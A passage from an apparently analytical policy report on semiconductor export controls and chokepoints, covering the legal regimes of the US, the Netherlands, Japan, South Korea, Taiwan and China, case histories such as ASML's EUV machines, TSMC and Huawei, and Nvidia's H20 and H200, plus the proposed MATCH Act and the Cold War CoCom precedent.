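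The basic version of the economists' model, built around payment systems, predicts that every country leaves the system completely, because it assumes that the powerful state takes the entire gain. The general version predicts only a tendency to pull away. Chip supply chains should fragment less easily than payment systems, since a chip designer does not need its rivals to use TSMC. The model also has only one coercing state, whereas the AI chip supply chain has several, and the economists list competition among such states as unfinished work.

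In these models, even a small alternative source removes much of a supplier's power, so a country can protect itself by diversifying a few chokepoints and trading freely in everything else. For EUV machines, however, even a small alternative source would be very expensive to create.

### What a position in the network leaves out

Researchers who study value chains, the sequences of companies that turn materials into products, object that a country's position at one moment does not show how long that position will last. Fuller (2025), in *Technology and Economic Statecraft*, argues that Farrell and Newman's approach works well for information networks such as SWIFT but less well for physical goods, where the durability of a chokepoint depends on how companies work together. The objection applies equally to network maps like Beaumier and Cartwright's and to a formula that takes ω as given.

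Fuller identifies two conditions under which a chokepoint reinforces itself. The first is that the chokepoint is a platform that gains value as more people use it, so a better product alone will not displace it. The second is that supplier and customer exchange knowledge so closely that an outsider cannot learn what it needs to compete. Design software seems to meet the second condition, because foundries share early data with the established software companies. An earlier paper, Fuller (2022), took its two cases, design software and chipmaking equipment, from the American campaign against Huawei.

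In *Rethinking Export Controls*, Dallas (2024) questions the assumption that dominance in a few specialised technologies gives the United States reliable chokepoints. Dallas argues that market shares overstate American strength unless the supply chain is linear and ends in a product the target must have. AI accelerators fit that description better than most electronics, but a target country can still train models on a larger number of its older chips or write software that needs fewer chips.

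A large market share can give a state power that does not last, as deposition tools show. American companies have 91% of the market for plasma deposition in Lin's data, which would give them a multiplier of 0.48 at σ = 6, slightly more than in the 90% row of the table. Yet Chinese toolmakers have gained ground there. Fuller's second condition might have suggested that they would not, since toolmakers and chipmakers work closely together. But Chinese factories that could no longer buy American tools had to work closely with Chinese suppliers instead. Fuller concedes that the method predicts durability well only in certain industries.

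## What the laws let each state refuse

Export controls usually require a licence rather than ban exports outright. A government publishes a list of goods or buyers, and anyone who wants to export a listed good or sell to a listed buyer must apply for a licence. The government can refuse by rejecting the application, setting conditions that the buyer cannot meet, or never answering. The legal text therefore shows which exports a government could stop, but it does not predict how officials will decide.

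Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, presumed that it would deny licences to export AI chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for some of these chips. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, Nvidia's H200 can qualify for this review if the exporter certifies that American buyers have enough supply and an outside laboratory in the United States tests the chips. Exporters still need a licence, so BIS could go back to refusing without any new power.

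### How American controls work

BIS controls goods by type, destination, buyer and use. Its Commerce Control List describes products in technical terms and gives each class a code, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips and HBM. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the product's code and where it is going. The strictest chip rules apply to countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The Entity List names particular organisations, including Huawei and SMIC, and suppliers may need a licence to sell them goods that other Chinese companies can buy without one. Other rules apply when a seller knows that a product will go to a military user or an advanced chip factory.

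Few people outside the executive branch can stop BIS from restricting exports. Steinfeld, in *Chips, China and Choke Points*, notes that BIS can add a company to the Entity List without inviting public comment, and that it hears appeals against its own licence denials. Courts usually defer to the government on national security. Congress gave BIS most of these powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 but does not vote on individual listings.

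A company that exports without a required licence risks a fine of up to twice the value of the sale, and its managers can go to prison. BIS can also forbid it to deal in American goods, which for a foreign chip company may be worse than the fine. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for supplying Huawei with drives it had made outside the United States.

### How American law reaches a machine built abroad

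BIS's *Part 734* applies US export regulations to everything in the United States, American goods anywhere in the world, and some foreign goods. A foreign product can come under American law because of what it contains or how it was made.

The content rule has a minimum, known as the *de minimis* level. A foreign product bound for most countries, including China, normally comes under American law only if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. A $10 million machine would need more than $2.5 million of such parts. The threshold is 10% for a few countries such as Iran. Certain advanced chipmaking machines bound for China have no minimum, so a single American chip worth $50 is enough to bring such a machine under American law.

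The foreign direct product rule can apply even if a machine has no American parts. Suppose a South Korean company designs an advanced etching machine, builds it at home and sells it to a factory in China. Its controller chip comes from TSMC. Under the version of the rule in BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), American law reaches the machine in these steps:

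1. The etching machine is one of the listed types.
2. It contains a chip, and TSMC made that chip in a factory that uses a deposition machine from Applied Materials.
3. The deposition machine is a product of American technology. It also counts as a "major component" of TSMC's factory, which BIS defines as equipment essential to production, including test equipment.
4. The seller knows that the etching machine is going to China.
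5. The seller therefore needs an American licence, unless South Korea has equivalent controls of its own.

Nearly every modern machine passes the second and third steps. BIS found American tools so common in chip factories that it presumes any chip was made with at least one. A toolmaker could try to prove otherwise, but it would have to know how another company made the chip, which the toolmaker may have bought from a distributor.

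The fifth step depends on where the exporter is. The rule exempts exporters in listed countries. When BIS issued the rule in December 2024, the list included Japan, the Netherlands and Germany but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. A Japanese toolmaker could ship a machine from Japan without an American licence, but would need one to ship the same machine from a plant in Malaysia. A Chinese-owned company in Japan would also need a licence.

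Steinfeld counts eight versions of the foreign direct product rule, most of them written after 2018. Each is defined by a kind of American technology, a kind of product and a destination or buyer, according to a BIS comparison table. The version for one group of companies on the Entity List covers any product made with the specified technology, while the version in the example covers only certain machines. The rule also lets the United States restrict sales of South Korean HBM, because the factories that make it use American tools. South Korea's permission is therefore not enough for SK hynix or Samsung to sell advanced HBM to China.

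### People and software

American law also requires American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if none of the goods involved are American. A foreign toolmaker with American engineers has to keep them off such work or get a licence. Steinfeld reports that American suppliers stopped installing equipment and withdrew their staff from Chinese factories within days of the rule's publication in October 2022.

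Since December 2024 BIS has controlled software keys, the codes that unlock a program or renew permission to use it, in the same way as the software itself. This gives the United States more power over design software that a customer has already installed. If a program needs a new key every year, BIS can stop its lawful use by refusing a licence for the next key, though an illegal copy that needs no key would still work.

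### Chips in overseas data centres

Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed an American licence for advanced AI chips even when they operate elsewhere, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains. But a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in someone else's data centre, for example in Malaysia. The US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted this on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

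The new rule requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to any data centre that they know will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or the other embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant amount as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. This equals the performance of about 760 H100 chips, Nvidia's leading accelerator in 2023, or roughly one Vera Rubin rack. Data centres that work together as one system count as a single site, so a provider cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work across several linked buildings.

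A data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after it has received its chips. Data centres that did so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Washington cannot easily seize chips in another country, but it can block their owner from buying the next generation. Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users, so Chinese online shops and social networks can keep renting chips to run them.

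Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of resale to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS says it may also tighten access to chips for countries that tolerate evasion, or restrict imports from them.

Foundries must also presume that certain advanced processors are restricted AI chips unless the designer has approved status or other evidence shows that they are not. The November rule leaves designers in some countries with fewer ways to overcome that presumption. TSMC therefore has to apply an American test to its customers' designs before it ships their chips from Taiwan.

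BIS issued the rule, but according to its press release (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said they had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. The agency named in the law may therefore not be the one that decides.

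### The Netherlands and the European Union

The EU has a common list of dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses), but each national government decides on its own exporters' licences. ASML applies to the Dutch government for its licences, and the European Commission cannot grant or overturn them. For reasons of public security, a member state can also control goods that are not on the common list.

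The Netherlands needed its own licence requirement to control exports of ASML's best DUV machines because the EU's list does not cover them. The list covers lithography machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, which includes EUV machines. It also covers machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less, calculated with the Rayleigh criterion and k₁ set at 0.35. ASML's best DUV machines use 193-nanometre light and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, so the result is 0.35 × 193 / 1.35, or about 50 nanometres. The Dutch government introduced its requirement for advanced DUV machines in September 2023 and extended it to two older models a year later.

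The extension also moved licensing of those two models from the United States to the Netherlands by adding them to the Dutch control list. The United States claims authority over some DUV machines with any American content if they are going to advanced chip factories, unless the exporting country has put the machine on its own control list. This exemption depends only on the listing, so the Dutch government could in principle list a machine and then approve its sale.

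The United States can neither order a Dutch minister to refuse a licence nor override a Dutch refusal. BIS's regulations state that complying with them does not release anyone from foreign laws. An exporter covered by several countries' laws needs permission under all of them, so any one of those governments can block the sale.

Germany has less legal power over ASML than the company's dependence on Zeiss suggests. It can refuse a licence to export listed optics to China, but goods normally move freely within the EU. A member state may control some shipments to another member if it knows the goods will then leave the EU, but not if they will first be processed in the second country. ASML builds Zeiss's mirrors into a machine, so to stop those deliveries Germany would probably have to invoke the public-security exceptions in the EU treaties and defend the decision in court.

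### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan's controls come from its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. The cabinet decides broadly which kinds of goods need a licence, and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry sets the technical details and handles applications. In July 2023 Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, including machines for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. The rule covers every destination and does not name China, but China is not among the 42 countries and territories for which exporters can use a simpler procedure. Resists for EUV lithography are also on Japan's list, so the ministry could withhold them without a new law. The ministry can ban a company that breaks the rules from exporting for up to three years.

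South Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires a licence from the trade ministry to export listed strategic goods. A separate law lets the government block the transfer abroad of "national core technologies", which include methods for making advanced memory. This law is better suited to keeping manufacturing methods in the country than to stopping shipments of chips. To withhold finished memory from a friendly country such as the United States, the government would probably have to list HBM as a strategic good or use emergency trade powers.

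Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act has a similar list of strategic high-tech goods, which the economy ministry administers. Taiwan also keeps a list of foreign organisations that its companies need a licence to supply, and added Huawei and SMIC in June 2025. A wider ban on trade with a country needs the cabinet's approval, and the government must ask the legislature within a month to confirm it. TSMC needs government approval for large investments abroad, so the government can also influence where future chips are made. The government's policy is to keep the newest processes on the island.

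### China

China's Export Control Law took effect in December 2020. The Ministry of Commerce licenses exports of dual-use goods, and regulations from 2024 consolidated its control lists and licensing procedures. The law lets the government punish foreign organisations and people who violate its controls, and take reciprocal measures against a country that abuses export controls to harm China. Companies that export without a licence face fines of several times the value of the sale.

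China has used this system mostly for minerals, and some of the best-known restrictions are not currently in force. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

| Introduced | What it restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Gallium and germanium, by licence | In force, with easier terms promised for American users |
| December 2024 | Gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, by a near-total ban | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
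| December 2024 | All dual-use goods to American military users | In force |
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths, by licence | In force |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, and some foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The 2024 ban is suspended, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), but the restriction on military users remains, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The April 2025 list includes dysprosium and terbium, which magnet makers add to keep magnets strong when hot. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that exporters still need a licence for each case.

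China's October 2025 rules would have applied abroad much as the American ones do. A foreign manufacturer of listed products such as magnets would have needed a Chinese licence to export them if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value. A $10,000 magnet assembly made in Germany would have needed a licence if it contained $10 of Chinese rare earths, while the usual American content rule would require more than $2,500 of controlled American parts before it applied. The Chinese rules also called for case-by-case review of goods intended for making processors at 14 nanometres or below, or the equipment to make them.

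The rule on foreign content was due to start on 1 December 2025, but China suspended it in November, so it has never applied. China extended the suspension on 9 November 2026, just before it ran out, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report. China has not repealed the rules, so they could take effect in January without new legislation.

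In return, the United States suspended a rule of its own, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes. The rule extended the Entity List to companies at least half-owned by those on it, which would have added thousands of subsidiaries. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the American suspension to 10 January 2027 too.

### Refusing without an export ban

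A licensing office can hold up a factory just by working slowly. China's regulations give the Ministry of Commerce 45 working days, or about nine weeks, to decide on a dual-use export application, not counting time spent consulting experts. A factory with six weeks' stock can run out before that deadline without any application being refused. The government can blame the paperwork, then speed up approvals when it gets what it wants. Deliberate delay is also hard to prove from outside, since the office may simply have too few staff.

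Governments can also block servicing by controlling spare parts, software updates and technical help. In May 2026 BIS told genuine data-centre operators that its new guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing their chips "until further notice" (Holland & Knight, 2026). The wording implies that BIS thinks it could later require them to stop.

A state can also take control of a company's decisions. In September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked the 1952 Goods Availability Act against Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in Nijmegen. The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions but left the shares with their Chinese owner. The minister suspended the order in November. The law is meant to keep essential goods available, so it is better suited to stopping an owner from moving production abroad than to cutting off foreign customers.

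The most drastic possibility is disabling machines remotely. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC could do this to TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan, and that ASML had assured Dutch officials that it could. The report relied on unnamed sources, and neither company has publicly demonstrated a remote shutdown. One is plausible because software controls the machines, but nobody outside the companies knows whether an invader's engineers could restart them. It is also unclear which law would let a government order the shutdown. In 2022, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, made the more modest claim that an invader could not run the factories without constant contact with foreign suppliers.

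There is less evidence for remote shut-offs in AI chips. Nvidia says its chips have no kill switch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classes enforcement built into chips among the least mature of 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware. One proposal would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each of which would disable essential circuits unless it had a valid licence. At up to 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use about 0.5% of the transistors in an H100, so they would need little space. But nobody has built a working prototype, and chips already in data centres would not have the feature. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it and four more years before enough chips in use had it.

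### Why governments use different tools

Bradford, Li and Waxman argue in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* that constitutions and ties between government and business shape states' technology policies as much as foreign threats do. They expect the United States to prefer export controls run by the executive branch to large-scale industrial policy. An American president can tighten a control within weeks through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but needs Congress to fund new factories. China's leaders have more direct influence over companies and banks, so they expect Beijing to keep relying on state-led investment. The EU splits power between Brussels and the member states, and the three scholars expect mostly national measures there, even as the EU tries to form a common strategy.

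The November 2026 rule fits their account of the United States, because the executive wrote it and put it into force before the public could comment. The Dutch controls on DUV machines fit their account of Europe. China's mineral controls show that a government that prefers investment can also refuse to sell.

Bradford and colleagues also expect domestic politics and business interests to slow the escalation. The fate of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, gives this some support. The Biden administration issued the rule in January 2025, and four months later, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The truce over rare earths and the Entity List is weaker support, because each government suspended its rule in exchange for a concession from the other.

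## Case histories of refusals aimed at China and the dispute among allies

The United States initiated all the major refusals of chip technology to China from 2019 to 2026, either by issuing a ban itself or by getting another government or a foreign company to refuse.

| What China lost | Who formally refused | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's EUV machines, 2019 | Dutch government | Still refused |
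| TSMC's chips for Huawei, 2020 | TSMC, under an American rule | Still refused |
| Advanced AI chips and tools, October 2022 | United States | In force, with many changes |
| Advanced DUV machines and other tools, 2023–2024 | Dutch and Japanese governments | In force |
| HBM, December 2024 | United States | In force |
| Nvidia's H20, April 2025 | United States | Reversed within months |
| EDA software, May 2025 | United States | Lifted in July 2025 |
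| Nvidia's H200, from 2023 | United States | Available by licence since January 2026, but Nvidia has stopped shipping it |

### The Dutch licence for an EUV machine

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine, worth about $150 million, to a Chinese customer that press reports identified as SMIC. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. An audit found too little American content in the machine for the 25% rule to apply, so they had to persuade the Dutch. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale in June 2019, and in July officials gave Prime Minister Mark Rutte an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. Soon afterwards the Dutch government decided not to renew the licence.

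The Dutch government never announced a formal refusal. ASML said only that it was waiting for a new licence, and it could wait because it had other customers, who bought 26 EUV machines in 2019. SMIC kept using DUV machines, and no EUV machine has gone to China since.

The Dutch government had the legal authority to make the decision, but it acted under American pressure. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Charles Kupperman, then the American deputy national security adviser, had reminded Dutch officials that ASML's machines needed American parts and that Washington could block their export.

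### TSMC and Huawei

Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer in 2019, with about 14% of its revenue. The United States had put Huawei on the Entity List that May, but TSMC kept supplying it because its chips fell below the 25% threshold for American content. In May 2020 BIS closed this route with a Huawei-specific version of the foreign direct product rule, which covered chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American tools.

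TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after the announcement and told investors in July that it would stop deliveries in mid-September, when the grace period ended. Huawei used the four-month grace period to stockpile chips. It then sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, so that Honor could buy chips again. TSMC's revenue in dollars still rose 31% in 2020 because other customers wanted the capacity.

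Taiwan's government played almost no part in this. TSMC could in theory have defied Washington, but it would have risked losing the American machines and software it needed to make chips for all its other customers.

In October 2024 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, found that one of Huawei's AI accelerators contained a chip made by TSMC despite the ban. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese designer whose order matched the chip, though Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

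### The controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the United States went from restricting one company to restricting China as a whole. BIS limited China's access to advanced AI chips, chipmaking tools and American help for advanced chip factories before the Netherlands or Japan had agreed to do the same.

Nvidia responded within weeks by offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 accelerator with slower links to other chips. It later offered the H800, a similar version of the H100. Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of Cold War export controls and their lessons for China policy, reports that Chinese companies ordered more than $5 billion of Nvidia chips for 2023 and 2024. It also quotes an AI expert's estimate that a Chinese company could need 3,000 or more H800s to match 1,000 H100s. BIS banned both modified chips in October 2023, and Nvidia designed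 a weaker one, the H20.

The United States also gave Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC waivers to keep equipping their factories in China below the most advanced level, since a strict ban would have damaged South Korean and Taiwanese investments. Lind and Mastanduno see this as putting solidarity among the allies ahead of the embargo's effectiveness.

### Japan and the Netherlands join

The worst outcome for American toolmakers was that Chinese factories would buy from Tokyo Electron and ASML instead. American, Japanese and Dutch officials reached an understanding in January 2023 but published no text. The Japanese controls followed in July and the Dutch ones in September.

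A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands agreed only "under significant duress", with "hammers in the background", meaning American controls on foreign goods. Japan resisted further demands, including one to restrict sales of chemicals.

The delay of almost a year between the American controls and the Dutch ones let Chinese chipmakers stockpile equipment. Dutch licences also let ASML deliver some of its advanced DUV machines until the end of 2023. The Netherlands partly revoked one of those licences shortly before it expired, reportedly after a request from Washington, but most of the machines had probably been shipped by then. ASML gained from the rush to buy, though it lost some later sales.

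Both governments also let their companies keep servicing machines in China. American toolmakers could no longer do this at advanced factories, and Congress took up the difference in 2026.

### High-bandwidth memory

The early controls limited the processors China could buy but left it free to import memory for processors of its own. In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted advanced high-bandwidth memory (HBM), including memory made in South Korea. Samsung had the most to lose. Reuters had reported in August that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year, and that Huawei and other Chinese companies were already stockpiling HBM.

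South Korea issued no matching ban, but its memory makers had to follow the American rule. The rule did not cover memory already packaged with a processor that China could buy, so China still got HBM with each H20 it bought.

The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials wanted the United States to ease the HBM controls as part of a trade deal. The United States kept the controls. China's wish to have them eased suggests that they hurt it, although a negotiating government may also ask for things it could manage without.

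### Design software for five weeks

In late May 2025 BIS told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA that they needed licences to sell chip design software to China. Synopsys stopped its Chinese sales and withdrew its financial forecast. Siemens is German, but its software business complied too. BIS lifted the requirement at the start of July, and the companies restored access.

The refusal was part of a trade dispute in which the United States wanted China to release more rare earths. Lind and Mastanduno object to using export controls this way, arguing that a government undermines its own effort to limit a rival's military power when it trades the controls away. But if the aim was to get minerals, the episode looks like a success, since the two sides reached a deal.

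Five weeks was too short to test how well Chinese designers could work without the software. Many already had copies installed. Lind and Mastanduno cite interviews in which students at Tsinghua University in Beijing described getting Cadence and Synopsys programs through back channels or special licences.

### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 BIS required a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier BIS rules. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and orders it could not cancel. In July the administration promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Then China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws, and officials discouraged companies from buying. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

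The same thing happened with the H200, a much better chip. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow its sale to approved Chinese customers, and BIS changed its policy in January 2026. A 25% tariff applied to the chips when they passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July.

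China was now holding up the H200 chips, and let in the first ones in August under import licences granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but in November it said it had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Nvidia gave no reason. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, while several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. China wants to depend less on American technology, even though its companies are short of computing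 power.

Congress may soon limit the president's freedom to allow such sales. The House of Representatives' final version of the annual defence bill, published on 8 December, would cap shipments of some chips to China at half the volume shipped to US customers, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. If the cap applies to each model separately, it could become very low for an older chip that Americans no longer buy in large numbers. The bill would also require BIS to deny every licence for the most advanced chips. It includes the AI Overwatch Act, which aims to keep Blackwell-quality chips from China for at least 18 months.

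### Who could have decided otherwise

The Dutch and Japanese governments had the most freedom to refuse American demands, because the United States had not yet been willing to force its tool controls on their companies. Both governments delayed, narrowed the list of machines and kept servicing legal. South Korea and Taiwan had much less influence over the bans on HBM and on chips for Huawei, because the American rules applied directly to their companies. Geography explains little of this difference, since all four host important stages of the supply chain.

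Companies mostly decided how to comply with the export controls. Nvidia designed chips just below the limits, and ASML delivered what it could before the deadlines. Nvidia may also have helped change the policy, since its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before the January easing.

Washington could impose and lift controls within weeks, which made refusal a flexible bargaining tool but meant Chinese buyers could not count on a licence lasting. China's decision to hold back the H200 makes sense partly because a company that rebuilds its software around Nvidia's chips could lose access to them in the next dispute.

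### Threats that leave no record

Case histories may leave out threats that work. If a company drops a Chinese customer after a quiet phone call from an official, no government issues a ban and the company has no reason to publicize the call. The public knows about the Dutch decision of 2019 mainly because people involved talked to reporters. Published cases therefore overrepresent open disputes and probably make coercion look harder than it is. They also leave out the opposite kind of case, in which a government considered a refusal but decided against it for fear of retaliation.

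The cases also do not show what would have happened without a refusal. China had set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, five years before the Netherlands withheld the EUV machine, so it would have built some replacements anyway. SMIC might have made advanced processors more cheaply with EUV, but it might also have spent years learning to use the machines. The effect on Huawei is clearer, because TSMC was already making its chips and had strong commercial reasons to continue, but nobody knows how much Huawei would have invested in Chinese suppliers without the ban.

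### What the MATCH Act would require

Congressman Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close what his office's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026) calls critical gaps in export controls. Senators from both parties introduced a companion bill. As first written, the MATCH Act would have banned exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China, restricted five named Chinese companies and given allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

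Baumgartner later offered a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), with a longer timetable:

1. Within 90 days of enactment, American agencies review which chipmaking machines are "key chokepoint" equipment and which Chinese factories make advanced chips.
2. American diplomats ask allies to control those machines for the whole of China, and to presume that they will deny licences for anything going to those factories. Allies must also require licences for servicing there.
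3. After 240 days, the agencies tell Congress which allies have complied. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps.
4. For any ally that has not complied, the Commerce Department imposes American controls on its companies' exports and servicing.

If Congress passed this version at the end of December 2026, the Netherlands and Japan would have until late August 2027, or late October with the extension.

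Under the text's unusual definition of a chokepoint, the agencies would ask whether China or another country of concern makes a comparable machine in high volume, so a tool with several suppliers in allied countries could still qualify. The definition could also cover parts such as DUV light sources, optics and wafer clamps. A machine could leave the list once Chinese companies made good enough copies in large numbers.

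The agencies would have to reimpose American controls within 60 days of finding that an ally had seriously weakened its own, including through the way it handled licences. An ally therefore could not satisfy the law just by putting machines on its own control list and then approving their sale. The Netherlands would lose much of the discretion it now has.

### What it would do to DUV sales and servicing

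The bill mainly threatens ASML's DUV business. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of sales is at risk. That is close to ASML's entire Chinese revenue in 2025. The loss could be much smaller if the agencies left out older machines or the Dutch government granted many licences for ordinary factories. Nikon and Canon could lose DUV sales too, and Tokyo Electron could lose sales of etching and deposition tools.

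The servicing rule could hurt China sooner than the ban on new machines. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that some experts think the machines in China's advanced factories would stop working within a year without engineers from ASML and Tokyo Electron.

ChinaTalk's analyst doubts this. Many of the service engineers are Chinese, hired locally or through contractors, and could go to work for the factories if ASML left. Parts would be harder to replace. A DUV machine needs new laser components regularly, and these usually come from ASML's American subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton of Japan. Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply some of them. The United States could cut off Cymer's parts under its own law, but it would need Japan to stop Gigaphoton, or would have to apply American law there too.

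A complete halt within a year therefore seems unlikely, though output at the most advanced factories could fall. The analyst thinks losing ASML's machines altogether could stop advanced chipmaking in China for some years.

### Objections and replies

The Dutch government told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). It objects mainly on grounds of sovereignty, because it wants to decide for itself what Dutch companies may export, but it also fears economic damage. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, supported the Dutch position after a meeting of trade ministers, saying that export restrictions between allies should be "agreed not imposed" (The Star, 2026, *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML’s China business*).

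ASML has argued since before the bill that refusals encourage China to build its own machines. Peter Wennink, then its chief executive, told Bloomberg in January 2023, "If they cannot get those machines, they will develop them themselves". ASML has an interest in making this argument, but Chinese progress in etching and deposition supports it. The argument is weaker for lithography, because China already has strong reasons to copy ASML's machines and the hardest obstacles are technical.

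The sponsors' reply is partly in the bill's April text, which states that Chinese toolmakers should not benefit from American or allied components. The bill therefore aims to slow the rivals that a sales ban would encourage. The sponsors also want American companies to compete on equal terms with allied ones. ChinaTalk notes that allied companies can earn as much as a quarter of their income from servicing tools in China, work that American companies have to turn down at advanced factories. This difference is a good reason to treat the companies alike, but it does not show that extending the ban would leave China further behind.

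ChinaTalk also argues that the law would strengthen American negotiators, since they could tell China that Congress had ruled out bargaining over tool controls. It describes the controls as close to permanent, but the April text would expire after five years. If China retaliated anyway, the president would have one less concession to offer.

### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April 2026, but it then stalled for months. In early December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it to the annual defence bill. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the measure was too broad and might be delayed until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, arranged a trip to Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue against it.

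The House then included the MATCH Act in its final version of the defence bill. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that, as of 9 December, Congress was on track to pass the package within days. Support grew after lawmakers questioned Huang about the smuggling of Nvidia's chips to China, although the MATCH Act would fall hardest on Dutch and Japanese toolmakers.

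### The Cold War precedent

The United States and its allies had similar disputes over exports to the Soviet Union. From 1949 they coordinated their controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). This informal body met in Paris and drew up common lists of banned technology. It eventually had 17 members, mostly NATO countries plus Japan, and closed in 1994.

Lind and Mastanduno find that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its list was narrow and the United States usually deferred to its allies. The list then came under pressure to grow because civilian technology had military uses, American presidents used controls to punish Soviet behaviour, and members of Congress attacked officials who seemed too lenient. In the 1980s the Defense Department still wanted to restrict personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

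Enforcement also weakened. In the 1970s members requested thousands of exceptions a year, and some ignored the rules. Toshiba turned down Soviet requests for advanced milling machines until it learned that French companies were selling similar equipment. It then sold the machines, which the Soviet navy used to make quieter submarine propellers.

The chip controls have followed a similar course. Washington asked the Netherlands to hold back one kind of machine in 2019, added DUV machines to the request in 2023 and is now considering a ban that also covers servicing. Dutch resistance has grown from private hesitation to open rejection. This fits the claim that disputes recur as controls widen, but relations between Washington and Europe have also worsened for other reasons, including American threats to annex Greenland, so the comparison doesn't show how much the wider controls contributed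 to Dutch resistance.

Conditions for cooperation are worse now than they were under CoCom in one important respect. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade, and the Soviet army stood on the border of West Germany. China is a top trading partner for most countries that supply chip technology, and the Netherlands faces no direct military threat from it. But few companies make the most advanced tools, so the allies have fewer potential defectors to watch.

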